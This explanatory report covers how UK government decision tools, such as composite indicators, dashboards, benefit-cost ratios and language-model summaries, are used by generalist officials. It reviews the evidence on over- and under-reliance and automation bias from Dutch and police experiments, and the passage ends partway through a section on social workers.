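# Government decision tools used by officials without sector expertise, and how their outputs should be communicated

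## What government decision tools produce and who uses them

A government decision tool is software that turns data into a figure, ranking, forecast, recommendation or summary for an official, who remains responsible for the decision. The output is usually an aggregate, which stands for many underlying measurements or records. Governments need aggregates because they hold far more records than anyone could read, but the officials who read them often have little sector expertise. Sector expertise is knowledge of the field the decision concerns, such as health, transport or flood defence, as distinct from knowledge of the tool. Many of these readers are generalist officials, civil servants who decide or advise across fields without specialist training in each.

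### The outputs

Analysts make a composite indicator by scaling several measurements, weighting them and combining them into one score. The UK's Civil Service People Survey, held every autumn, similarly combines staff answers to several questions into each of its nine "theme scores". The score for pay and benefits was 31.7% in both 2023 and 2024, according to *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the civil service by the Institute for Government, a think tank. A dashboard displays many such figures and lets the user filter them. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser*, for example, breaks the workforce down by profession.

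A forecast gives a figure for something that has not happened yet. Departments can produce one with a simulation model, a set of equations describing how a system behaves, which analysts run forward under chosen assumptions. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation (the supervision of offenders in the community). It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit from the reform. That forecast, however it was produced, must have rested on assumptions about how contractors and offenders would behave. Gilbert (2026) compares it with the results in *How AI can transform policymaking*. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

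A predictive score applies to one case, such as a claimant or a tax return. The software looks for features that were associated with an outcome in past cases and returns a probability, a risk band or a flag. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions has experimented with tools that identify people in vulnerable situations so that staff can offer them support.

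The newest output is a summary written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write prose on request. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that more than 20,000 UK civil servants tried one such program, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for three months, using it to summarise long emails, update records and prepare reports. The headline result was an average saving of 26 minutes a day per user, which does not measure whether the summaries were right. Government also has its own toolkit, nicknamed Humphrey, whose uses include summarising the public's replies to consultations. Somebody who reads a two-paragraph summary in place of two hundred pages is relying on a condensed version of the material, as they would with an aggregate, even though the summary contains no number.

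### Who reads them

Caseworkers decide individual cases, such as asylum claims or benefit payments. The UK civil service groups its staff by skill into "professions", and most caseworkers belong to the one called "operational delivery". This profession also includes prison officers, Jobcentre staff, and managers and support staff who may rarely meet the public. It accounts for 54% of civil servants and 85% of those in the most junior grades. Caseworkers may know the field well from seeing many cases, and they can compare a tool's score with the case file or the person in front of them.

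Policy generalists advise ministers on what to do about a whole class of cases, and work from indices, forecasts and summaries. They have no single case to compare these outputs with, so to check one they have to find other evidence or someone who knows the subject. The policy profession makes up only 6.9% of the civil service. That figure is slightly imprecise because, as the Institute for Government's *What do civil servants do?* points out, staff in ministers' private offices probably count as policy officials although they do not develop policy.

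A senior official who never opens the tool sees its output only in a briefing, into which a policy official has copied one figure or paragraph, perhaps without its caveats. The senior official is relying on a colleague who relied on the software, and can check the basis for the output only by asking. Senior officials are more likely to come from policy advice than from the front line. Policy staff hold 26% of senior civil service posts and operational delivery staff 13%, even though operational staff outnumber policy staff nearly eight to one across the service.

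### Why sector expertise is often thin

The UK civil service employed 558,000 people in March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. No published figure shows how many of them know the sector they work on. Officials in the policy profession are counted the same way whether they have spent fifteen years on flood defence or arrived last month. However, several pieces of indirect evidence suggest that sector expertise is thin.

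Tradition is one reason officials lack sector expertise. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), Antonia Romeo's annual lecture as Cabinet Secretary, the UK's most senior official, traced the generalist to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854. That report recommended recruiting by examination, promoting on merit and placing first appointments on a uniform footing. Romeo credits the uniform footing with establishing the concept of the generalist.

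The policy profession has added 19,600 staff since March 2016, an increase of 118%, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*. More than half of today's policy posts therefore either did not exist then or were not recorded as policy.

Officials also change jobs. In 2024/25, 8.9% of civil servants left the service or transferred to another department, down from 12.7% the year before. The figure leaves out moves within a department, which the government does not publish. An official who goes from railways to aviation within the Department for Transport is not counted, though she has lost most of her sector knowledge. The Institute for Government suspects that recruitment freezes explain part of the fall, and that moves within departments may have risen. It blames the frequent moves on incentives, since many civil servants feel they must change jobs to get a promotion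 or a pay rise. Turnover has been much higher in some departments, passing 50% at the Department of Health and Social Care in 2022/23 as staff who had arrived for the pandemic left.

Rotation does help the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which deal with the business of every other department, because they can borrow staff who have worked in those departments. But no official can have worked in all of them, so a decision that spans several will always be partly outside the experience of the official drafting it.

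Teams can be small as well. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport has 2,185 staff, while the Ministry of Justice has over 90,000. In a department as small as Culture, Media and Sport, a handful of people may cover a subject, and if one of them leaves there may be nobody to ask. Specialists in the tools are scarce too. Operational research, the profession that builds mathematical models of how systems work, had 1,140 members in 2025, roughly one civil servant in 480.

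Gilbert complains, for example, that nobody weighed the evidence before the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales in April 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents". She presumes that the people who made the decision had not read the sixty years of relevant research on labelling. She acknowledges that the research would not have settled the matter, as she could find no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. Officials themselves do not seem confident that Whitehall has enough expertise. In YouGov's *Civil servants on Whitehall* (2025), a poll of 101 civil servants of middle rank and above, 9% gave Whitehall the top mark out of five for having enough staff with deep expertise in specific areas. The sample is small, so the figure is only a rough guide.

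### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Suppose an official has to brief a minister on where the civil service has grown, and opens a dashboard of staff by profession. It shows that operational delivery staff at the Ministry of Defence went from 820 in 2022 to 10,820 in 2023. The official writes that the ministry took on 10,000 front-line workers in a year.

Suppose an official sees on a dashboard that the number of civil servants in a profession has risen, and writes that the government went on a hiring spree. It almost certainly did not, because civil servants report their own professions, many used to leave theirs out, and departments have been encouraging them to report it. The official has over-relied on the tool, which means following its output when it is wrong. If a colleague at the ministry says there was no hiring spree, and the official keeps the sentence because the dashboard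 carries official statistics, that is automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence.

Drill-down would have helped, by letting users move from an aggregate to its components, the records beneath them, and the assumptions used to combine them. Here one step is nearly enough. Over the same year, the number of civil servants whose profession was listed as "unknown or other" fell by about 15,400, and most of the new front-line workers had presumably been counted in that category.

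A figure sometimes changes because the rules for classifying records have changed. In February 2026, an MP asked why the number of policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade had risen by 90% in one year. The minister's written answer, *Civil Service* (Dearden, 2026), pointed to a March 2025 revision of the professions, which required the department to replace its International Trade profession with another category. An official who knew the department would have guessed this, but a generalist would have had to suspect that there was a note on classification and then find it.

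An official who has been misled in this way may dismiss the next surprising number, even if it is correct. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's staff grew by 17.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The department does have the extra staff, although about 930 of them transferred from the Cabinet Office's digital teams. Dismissing the increase as another quirk of recording would be under-reliance, which means rejecting a tool's output when it is right.

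Researchers who study people working with AI use the same two terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An official may distrust a tool but still follow it because the job requires it. Raees and Papangelis prefer to call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. How often someone agrees with the tool does not measure this, since a person who accepts everything from a very accurate tool will score well without judging any of the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, so their knowledge was closer to a generalist's than a specialist's, though what they had at stake may have differed.

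### What it means to use a tool well

An official uses a tool well when she makes a better decision than she would have without it and can give reasons for that decision.

That standard compares the official using the tool with the official working alone, so the tool's accuracy is not enough to show whether the tool meets it. A tool that is right nine times in ten does harm if the official would have been right more often without it, or overrules it at the wrong times. How well they do together depends on what the official does when the tool is right and when it is wrong. The comparison must also be with how officials actually make decisions, and even a fairly poor tool might improve on decisions made in a hurry by a few similar people. Gilbert, who argues for wider use of AI in policymaking and so is not a neutral source, recalls policies that "four blokes from the same school" put together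 overnight in a Downing Street room, for announcement in the morning.

The requirement to give reasons exists because good results are not enough in government. Under the Carltona principle, which Romeo dates to a Court of Appeal case of 1943, an official's decision counts as the minister's, so a minister may have to explain why a caseworker refused a claim. An official who always follows an accurate tool could make better decisions and still have no reason to give except that the score was high.

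It is often hard to tell whether someone made a better decision. Gilbert notes that reoffending data take two years to arrive, and that nobody could attribute the results to any one probation company. By the time the data arrive, the official who read the forecast may well have moved on. This is one reason so much of the evidence on decision tools comes from experiments, where researchers know the right answers in advance.

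### How widely officials used such tools in 2026

Most of the available figures count use of AI, which only partly overlaps with use of decision tools. They include officials who use a chatbot to tidy up an email but leave out those who read a conventional index every morning. The figures are best read as a guide to how far language models had spread by 2026, in addition to the dashboards and forecasts that departments already had.

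In the autumn 2025 People Survey, published in February 2026, 27% of civil servants said AI was saving them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reported a share of 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and around 22% at HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions. It attributed the gap to access to tools, digital skill and the kind of work each department does. Caseworkers are concentrated in the departments with the low figures, but they do not necessarily see fewer outputs, because they may not think of a risk flag inside a case-handling system as AI or as saving them time.

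Managers report more use. Otto and Donaghy surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for managers and professionals in public service, in August and September 2025. Of these, 63% had used AI themselves and another 26% knew of others who had. Among those who had come across it at work, 75% mentioned processing documents and information, 25% technical and analytical work, and 25% specialised operational applications. Nine in ten cited only basic, personal use. Members who chose to respond may be keener on AI, or more worried by it, than their colleagues. Still, the pattern suggests that managers saw summaries more often than scores.

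Other countries look similar. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports Gallup figures for the United States. In late 2025, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, including 21% who used it daily or several times a week. In mid-2023, only 17% used it at all. Digital.govt.nz reports that New Zealand's 2025 survey of public bodies found most uses in supporting work such as data, administration and communications, and few in services that deal directly with the public.

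All these counts probably miss officials' use of AI on their own phones. One interviewee in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* said that many British civil servants use ChatGPT this way. A summary made like this can end up in a briefing with no sign of where it came from, and the senior reader would have no reason to ask.

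## How many measurements become one number, and what is lost

To build a composite indicator, analysts choose the measurements, fill gaps in the data, then scale, weight and combine the measurements into one number. Anyone with the data and the method can repeat the arithmetic, so a composite indicator is easier to inspect than a chatbot's answer. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

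Any of those choices can change the result. Suppose a ministry scores three districts from 0 to 100 on three services and plans to give extra money to the district with the lowest overall score.

| District | Health | Transport | Flood protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 58 |

### Choosing, filling and scaling

The meaning of the flood column depends on what the analysts chose to measure. If they counted kilometres of flood wall, district A might score 10 because it sits on a hill and needs no walls. If they measured how many homes are safe from a serious flood, 10 means that most of the district's homes are in danger. The OECD complains that indices too often mix inputs, such as research spending, with outputs, such as new products. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns developers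 that defining the concept and the indicators may take up to two-thirds of their time. From here on, the flood score measures safe homes, so A's 10 is a bad result.

Some districts will not report all their figures. Analysts can drop a district with missing data or estimate the missing figure, which statisticians call imputation. If A had not reported its flood score and analysts had filled the gap with the average of B and C, they would have entered 56.5 instead of 10, raising A's average across the three services from 60 to 75.5. Districts may fail to report a figure because it is bad, and the OECD points out that no statistical test can detect this. Analysts can partly address the problem by filling each gap several times with different plausible values and checking how much the result changes.

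Waiting times come in weeks and bus services in journeys per day, so analysts have to convert them before adding them up. The most common method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

When scores are rescaled against the districts being compared, each district's score depends on which others are included. One exceptionally good district stretches the scale and pushes the others together near the bottom. If the ministry had rescaled the scores in the table against these three districts alone, every district would have received a zero for something, because each is the worst of the three at one service. Analysts can instead standardise the scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every component the same spread. The example assumes a scale with fixed limits, so a district's score does not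 depend on the other districts.

### Weighting and combining

Weights are fractions that add up to one, and the OECD regards them as value judgements whatever method produces them. Most indices use equal weights, which is still a choice and can have odd effects. If an index has five measurements of health, one of transport and one of flood protection, equal weights give health five-sevenths of the total. Alternatively, experts can share out a budget of points among the measurements. They struggle with more than about ten, and they may give points to whatever needs urgent action, which is not necessarily what matters most.

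There are two common ways to combine the weighted scores:

Weighted arithmetic mean: I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Weighted geometric mean: I = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ

Here, I is the index, x₁ to xₖ are the scaled scores, w₁ to wₖ are the weights, and ^ means "to the power of". With three equal weights, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product.

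The arithmetic means are 60 for A, 56 for C and 55 for B. The geometric means are 55 for B, about 54.6 for C and about 41.6 for A. The order reverses, so the ministry's money goes to B under one formula and to A under the other.

This happens because a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. In an arithmetic mean with equal weights, one extra point for health cancels one lost point for flood protection, however bad the flood protection already is. A's high scores for hospitals and buses therefore hide its low score for flood defences.

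A flood engineer would probably object that a serious flood would close the roads and perhaps the hospital, so A's good marks for health and transport hold only while the river stays low. Adding up the scores assumes that each service contributes separately. The OECD cites experiments on acidifying pollutants, which together damage plants far more than the sum of their separate effects would suggest. A generalist who reads only "60, ranked first" has no reason to consider such interactions. Even if she saw the 10, she might read it as one weak mark out of three, unrelated to the other two.

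The geometric mean limits compensation, and it also makes a district's gain depend more on which score improves. Ten more points for flood protection would raise A's geometric mean from 41.6 to 52.4, while ten more for health would raise it only to 43.1. Under the arithmetic mean, either improvement adds 3.3 points. The OECD concludes that geometric averaging gives places a stronger incentive to improve whatever they do worst. However, geometric averaging does not protect against bad data. With the imputed flood score of 56.5, A's geometric mean would be about 74 and A would return to first place.

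Some statisticians would rule out compensation. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, describe a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Analysts compare places in pairs and give each component's whole weight to whichever place did better, whether by one point or by eighty. This would not help the people in A's flood zone, because A beats both B and C on health and transport, so it wins each comparison by two components to one and comes first again. A ministry that wants to identify places where one service is dangerously poor would need a separate rule, such as a minimum score for flood protection that no other service can offset.

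### Why a weight does not measure influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) showed that a component with a weight of 20% usually does not decide a fifth of the result, although most readers would assume it does. Saisana and Saltelli had helped to write the OECD handbook, so the criticism did not come from opponents of indices.

Suppose a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the variance of the publication scores (a measure of how widely they spread) is seven times that of the others, and the three are unrelated, publications account for about 78% of the variance in the total and teaching for about 11%. The dean can standardise the scores so that they all spread equally. But if people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration each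 account for about 66% of the variance and publications for 23%. These shares add up to more than 100% because correlated components overlap.

The measure behind these percentages is:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] ÷ V(y)

In this formula, y is the index, xᵢ is one component and V is variance. E(y | xᵢ) is the average index score among places with a given value of that component. Sᵢ is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the component and the index have a straight-line relationship, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation.

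Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indices. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, employers' opinions had a weight of 10% and the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20%. When Saltelli and colleagues rescaled the influences to add up to 100%, employers' opinions had 24% of the influence and the staff ratio had 9%. Anyone who chose a university from that table because it seemed to reward teaching was relying on a component with less than half the influence its weight implied.

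The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components weights ranging from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and for income, yet all four had nearly the same influence. Fixing any one of them would have removed 78% to 84% of the variance in the index (Sᵢ between 0.78 and 0.84). Countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others, so Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic". The largest gap between weight and influence was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two components had the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth.

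Adjusting the weights until each component has the influence developers want can require a negative weight, which means a place would lose points by improving on that component. Paruolo and colleagues found this for four of the five indices whose weights they tried to adjust. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, whose developers improved the next edition after discussing the findings with the researchers. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index gave equal weights to three components, and these did have roughly equal influence.

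Sᵢ does not show whether a component moves with the index or against it, because squaring the correlation removes the minus sign. In the three-district example, flood protection has a correlation of about −0.97 with the equal-weight average, so districts with safer homes tend to score lower overall. Sᵢ would only show that flood protection is very influential. Three districts are too few for statistics, but a real index can have the same defect, and the European Commission advises developers to look for components whose correlation with the index is below −0.3. Influence also does not measure urgency. If every district scored 10 for flood protection, it would be the first thing to fix but would have no influence on the ranking.

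### From a rank to a range of ranks

The index depends heavily on the analysts' choices, so they can recalculate it under other reasonable choices to see how far each place moves. This is called uncertainty analysis. The table below shows the results for the three districts, using three possible weights for flood protection and both formulas. Health and transport share the remaining weight equally.

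| Flood weight | Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Arithmetic | 70.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | A, C, B |
| 20% | Geometric | 55.3 | 55.0 | 53.9 | A, B, C |
| 33% | Arithmetic | 60.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 | A, C, B |
| 33% | Geometric | 41.6 | 55.0 | 54.6 | B, C, A |
| 50% | Arithmetic | 47.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | C, B, A |
| 50% | Geometric | 29.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 | C, B, A |

Every district comes first at least once and last at least once, so an accurate league table would give each of them a rank of "1 to 3". Those ranges would not show how close the scores are or how often each rank occurs. B and C stay within a few points of each other throughout, so their order hardly matters. A is always either first or last, three times each.

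Sensitivity analysis, the companion method, finds the choices that affect the result most. For A, the most important choice is the flood weight. At 20%, A comes first under both formulas, and at 50% it comes last under both. A's rank depends on the formula only at 33%. The ministry therefore needs to discuss how much flood safety matters compared with hospitals and buses, and ministers have a better claim than analysts to decide that.

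A full analysis would also vary the list of indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scaling and the likely measurement errors. In 2008 the OECD found that very few studies considered this kind of uncertainty. The European Commission now tells developers to publish ranks and scores with confidence intervals, although the wording of a range affects how officials interpret it. A range covers only the alternatives the analysts tried, and it cannot show whether the index measures the right thing. For example, an index of flood walls might produce very stable ranks and still lead officials to fund a district on a hill, which has little need for walls.

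### The case for adding things up

The OECD describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into an index. "Aggregators" think a single summary number is meaningful and gets policymakers' attention, while "non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

If an official gets three separate scores for each district and has one budget to divide, she has to weigh the scores in her head. Nobody can check the weights she uses, and they may change from one district to the next without her noticing. An index applies the same weights to every district, and the weights are written down, so people can object to them.

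Writing down the weights also exposes the trade-offs. With the arithmetic mean, A stays ahead of C until the weight on flood protection passes about 38%, and drops to last place once the weight passes 40%. A minister who learns this can ask whether flood protection deserves 40% of the total weight, which is much easier to argue about than whether A is "doing well". But publishing the weights does not justify them. In a 2009 report quoted by Paruolo and colleagues, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others praised index developers for being open about their weights but complained that the developers seldom defended the values behind them.

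Some aggregates are better justified than others. Gross domestic product adds up bread, haircuts and machine tools, and few people find this strange, because the weights are market prices and economists have spent decades on the theory. A new index of "competitiveness" or "sustainability" has a much weaker basis for its weights. The OECD recommends using composite indicators to start a discussion, then going back to the components to see what explains the score. Used this way, a composite helps a generalist who has to review forty districts in a morning.

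### The benefit-cost ratio

Governments rely on another aggregate when they decide what to build. The benefit-cost ratio is:

BCR = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs

A benefit-cost ratio of 2 means that society gets £2 of benefits for every £1 of costs, counting only the benefits and costs that analysts can express in money. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on assessing proposals, explains how to calculate the ratio.

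The benefit-cost ratio has the same parts as a composite indicator, with money as the common scale and prices as the weights. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), transport appraisals value an hour saved on a commute at £16 and an hour saved on a leisure trip at £7, wherever in the country the traveller lives. A large enough saving in travel time can fully offset any harm that has a price.

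"Present value" involves another weight, which depends on when a benefit arrives. Analysts reduce future benefits by a discount rate, because people generally prefer benefits sooner. The rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and lower after that. At 3.5%, a benefit of £100 in 30 years' time counts as about £36 today. Two professors, Ben Groom and Mark Freeman, reviewed the rate for the Treasury and recommended 3.0%, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). At that rate, the same £100 counts as about £41. The lower rate would make projects that pay off slowly, such as flood defences and railways, look better even if their designs stayed the same.

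A benefit-cost ratio can change depending on whether analysts add a harm to the costs or subtract it from the benefits. Suppose a road brings £300 million of benefits, costs £100 million to build and does £60 million of damage through carbon emissions. If analysts add the damage to the costs, the ratio is 300 ÷ 160, or about 1.9. If they subtract it from the benefits, the ratio is 240 ÷ 100, or 2.4. Society is £140 million better off either way. The UK government acknowledges this ambiguity and asks analysts to explain which method they used, but an official who sees only the ratio would not know that the analysts had a choice.

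The ratio also leaves out whatever has no price, such as HM Treasury's examples of a better business environment and a lower security risk. A ratio below one therefore does not prove that a project does more harm than good. The ratio also does not show who gains, who pays, how likely the project is to go wrong, or whether it meets the minister's objective.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2020* found that many proposals had a weak strategic case, meaning they did not properly explain what the project was for. The choice between options then became "heavily reliant" on the benefit-cost ratio. Officials spent time boosting the ratio, sometimes by including benefits that were unlikely to appear, and the result was often "spuriously accurate". Ministers faced what the review called a "black box". Many councils lacked the staff for the technical work and hired consultants, some of whom may have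 had instructions to produce a high ratio.

Five years later, the HM Treasury review reported "continued over-emphasis" on the ratio. People it consulted complained of arbitrary thresholds, under which a project could get money only if its ratio was above 1.0 or 2.0. Under a threshold of 2.0, the road in the example would pass or fail depending on where the analysts had put the carbon. Many also believed that the ratio favoured London and the south-east. The review found no conclusive evidence of this, but conceded that the government published too few business cases to show the opposite. Both reviews drew heavily on consultation, so they are better evidence that the complaint was widespread than of how often a ratio decided whether a project got money.

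UK government guidance now tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is below a threshold, and to compare ratios only between options with the same objectives. Officials should not, for example, use ratios to choose between a flood wall and a bus route. Advice to ministers should include a summary table showing the unpriced effects, the risks, the cost to public funds and the distribution of gains and losses alongside the priced figures.

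HM Treasury called these changes "a fundamental shift" in June 2026, but admitted that departments had yet to make them routine. Some doubt is reasonable, because the Treasury also tried to reduce reliance on the ratio after the 2020 review, and the 2025 review found that this reliance had continued. Busy officials will still find a single number convenient under the new guidance.

The switching value, a technique in the guidance, seems particularly useful to somebody without sector expertise. It is the value that an uncertain item would need to reach for the conclusion to change. Suppose a flood scheme costs £100 million and has £80 million of priced benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.8. Its unpriced benefits, such as residents' peace of mind, would have to be worth £20 million for the scheme to break even. A generalist who cannot put a value on peace of mind can still ask a flood specialist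 whether £20 million is plausible for the number of homes involved.

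## Whether officials defer to a tool's output

The Treasury's reviews found that officials relied too heavily on one ratio, and many researchers expect officials to rely on algorithms in the same way. Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from experiments in aviation and healthcare, where people tended to follow an automated aid even when it conflicted with other indicators. Most experiments with officials have found the opposite. When officials had other evidence, most overruled the tool, and some may have given it too little weight.

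### Choosing which teacher to let go

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reported three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were asked to imagine that they sat on the board of a secondary school and had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. About half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

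The researchers made the scores and the written evaluations disagree. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8, but the worst written evaluation always went to one of the two higher-scoring teachers. A participant who dismissed the teacher with a 4 was therefore relying on the score over the written evaluations. If participants had picked at random, a third of them would have done this.

The consultants matter to the design because people might follow any number presented with confidence, whoever produced it. Earlier studies of risk scores in American courts compared people who saw a score with people who saw none, so they could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or to advice in general.

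The table below gives the share of participants who let go the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Date | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation rather than follow the advice they were given. In 2020, participants followed the algorithm and the consultants at slightly different rates, but the differences could easily be chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and a gap that large would appear only about six times in a thousand if the source of the advice made no difference. In their abstract, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this result as supporting their earlier findings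 on automation bias. This is accurate, since none of the experiments found automation bias, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

The algorithm's low score may have had almost no influence on their decisions. While 4.8% let go the teacher with the lowest score, 6.0% let go a teacher with a mixed evaluation and a higher score.

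These civil servants worked for ministries, provinces, municipalities, water boards, the police and the defence sector, so few are likely to have been experts in school staffing. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for generalist officials, although they were older on average than Dutch civil servants as a whole and a smaller share were women.

The survey went out about two weeks after the Dutch government resigned, in mid-January 2021, over a childcare benefit scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to pick out claims that looked risky, and nationality was one of the features it used. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed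 the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. The distrust therefore probably came from the scandal, and it may have faded since.

The scandal is also a reason not to read too much into a survey. Tax officials had checked the flagged claims by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that their investigations were discriminatory too. Unlike survey respondents, they were making these decisions with a workload and a manager, and nobody had set out the contrary evidence for them in a table.

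It is also unclear whether the participants were right to overrule the score, because the teachers were fictional and no correct answer exists. If a score really is 95% accurate, a board should probably give it more weight than one personnel officer's impression, so most of the participants may have relied on it too little. They may also have doubted the 95% figure, which would be sensible if a supplier had offered it without evidence. The experiments therefore show that people did not favour an algorithm over a human adviser, but not whether they used the algorithm well.

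### Advice that fits a stereotype

People might also show selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, including stereotypes. To test for this, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher in the March 2020 experiment and again with the civil servants. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

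Among citizens, 12.3% let go the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Among civil servants the pattern reversed, with 5.0% and 8.3%. Splitting the results by the source of the score gives a more complicated picture:

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
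| Citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Nearly all of the citizens' bias appeared when the advice came from consultants. When it came from the algorithm, the surname made a difference of one percentage point. The gap between the two sources could be due to chance, so the result does not prove that algorithms reduce the bias. But it gives very little support to the claim that people adhere selectively to algorithms in particular.

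Even the combined result for citizens is fragile. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). When the researchers excluded people who had not read the task properly, the difference shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination, at least for a time. They acknowledge that the civil servants may instead have wanted to look fair. The invitation came from a panel linked to the government, and people in survey experiments often hide their prejudices. The data cannot separate these explanations.

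### Police officers and escape routes

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a tool closer to its participants' own work. In May and June 2021, it surveyed 124 Dutch police officers, nearly all qualified for street duty. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

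The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which place experienced officers would choose. Cash machine robbers, for instance, almost always leave by motorway in a fast car, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The system recommended the expected place to some participants and the unexpected one to others. It also gave some participants a one-sentence reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

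Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Against the officer's experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with the officer's experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement with experience raised trust by about 0.4 points. The reasons had no statistically significant effect, though a small effect might have shown up in a larger sample. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28% higher odds that an officer would follow the recommendation, but that estimate is imprecise and only just significant.

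In a study by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted AI recommendations somewhat less when these contradicted what they already thought, but still rated them above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The researchers' conclusion that officers trust AI only when it confirms their views is therefore too strong. It is also hard to tell whether the confirming recommendations changed anyone's decision, because an officer who already planned to go to the motorway would have counted as following a recommendation to go there. A group that received no recommendation might have helped to answer this, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses.

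It can be reasonable to trust a surprising recommendation less. If robbers almost always take the motorway, a tool that sends officers elsewhere may well be wrong. But an officer with a mistaken or prejudiced belief would also distrust recommendations that contradicted it and accept those that matched it. Selten and colleagues therefore doubt that a fair tool could do much to correct unfair officers. A generalist official may have no such experience to compare the tool's output with, which could remove a useful check on the tool as well as a source of bias.

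*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later experiment on predictive policing, compared written, visual and combined explanations, using retired police officers and members of the public. The combined form made the retired officers feel more trust but did not improve their decisions, and none of the forms helped people trust the tool to the right degree.

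### Social workers who set the score aside

Interviews can reveal things that surveys miss, such as what people do with a tool they have learned to dislike. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United States and the United Kingdom about three tools that flag or score children at risk. Two used machine learning, and the third applied fixed rules.

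Of 13 practitioners, nine combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two practitioners fitted two categories.

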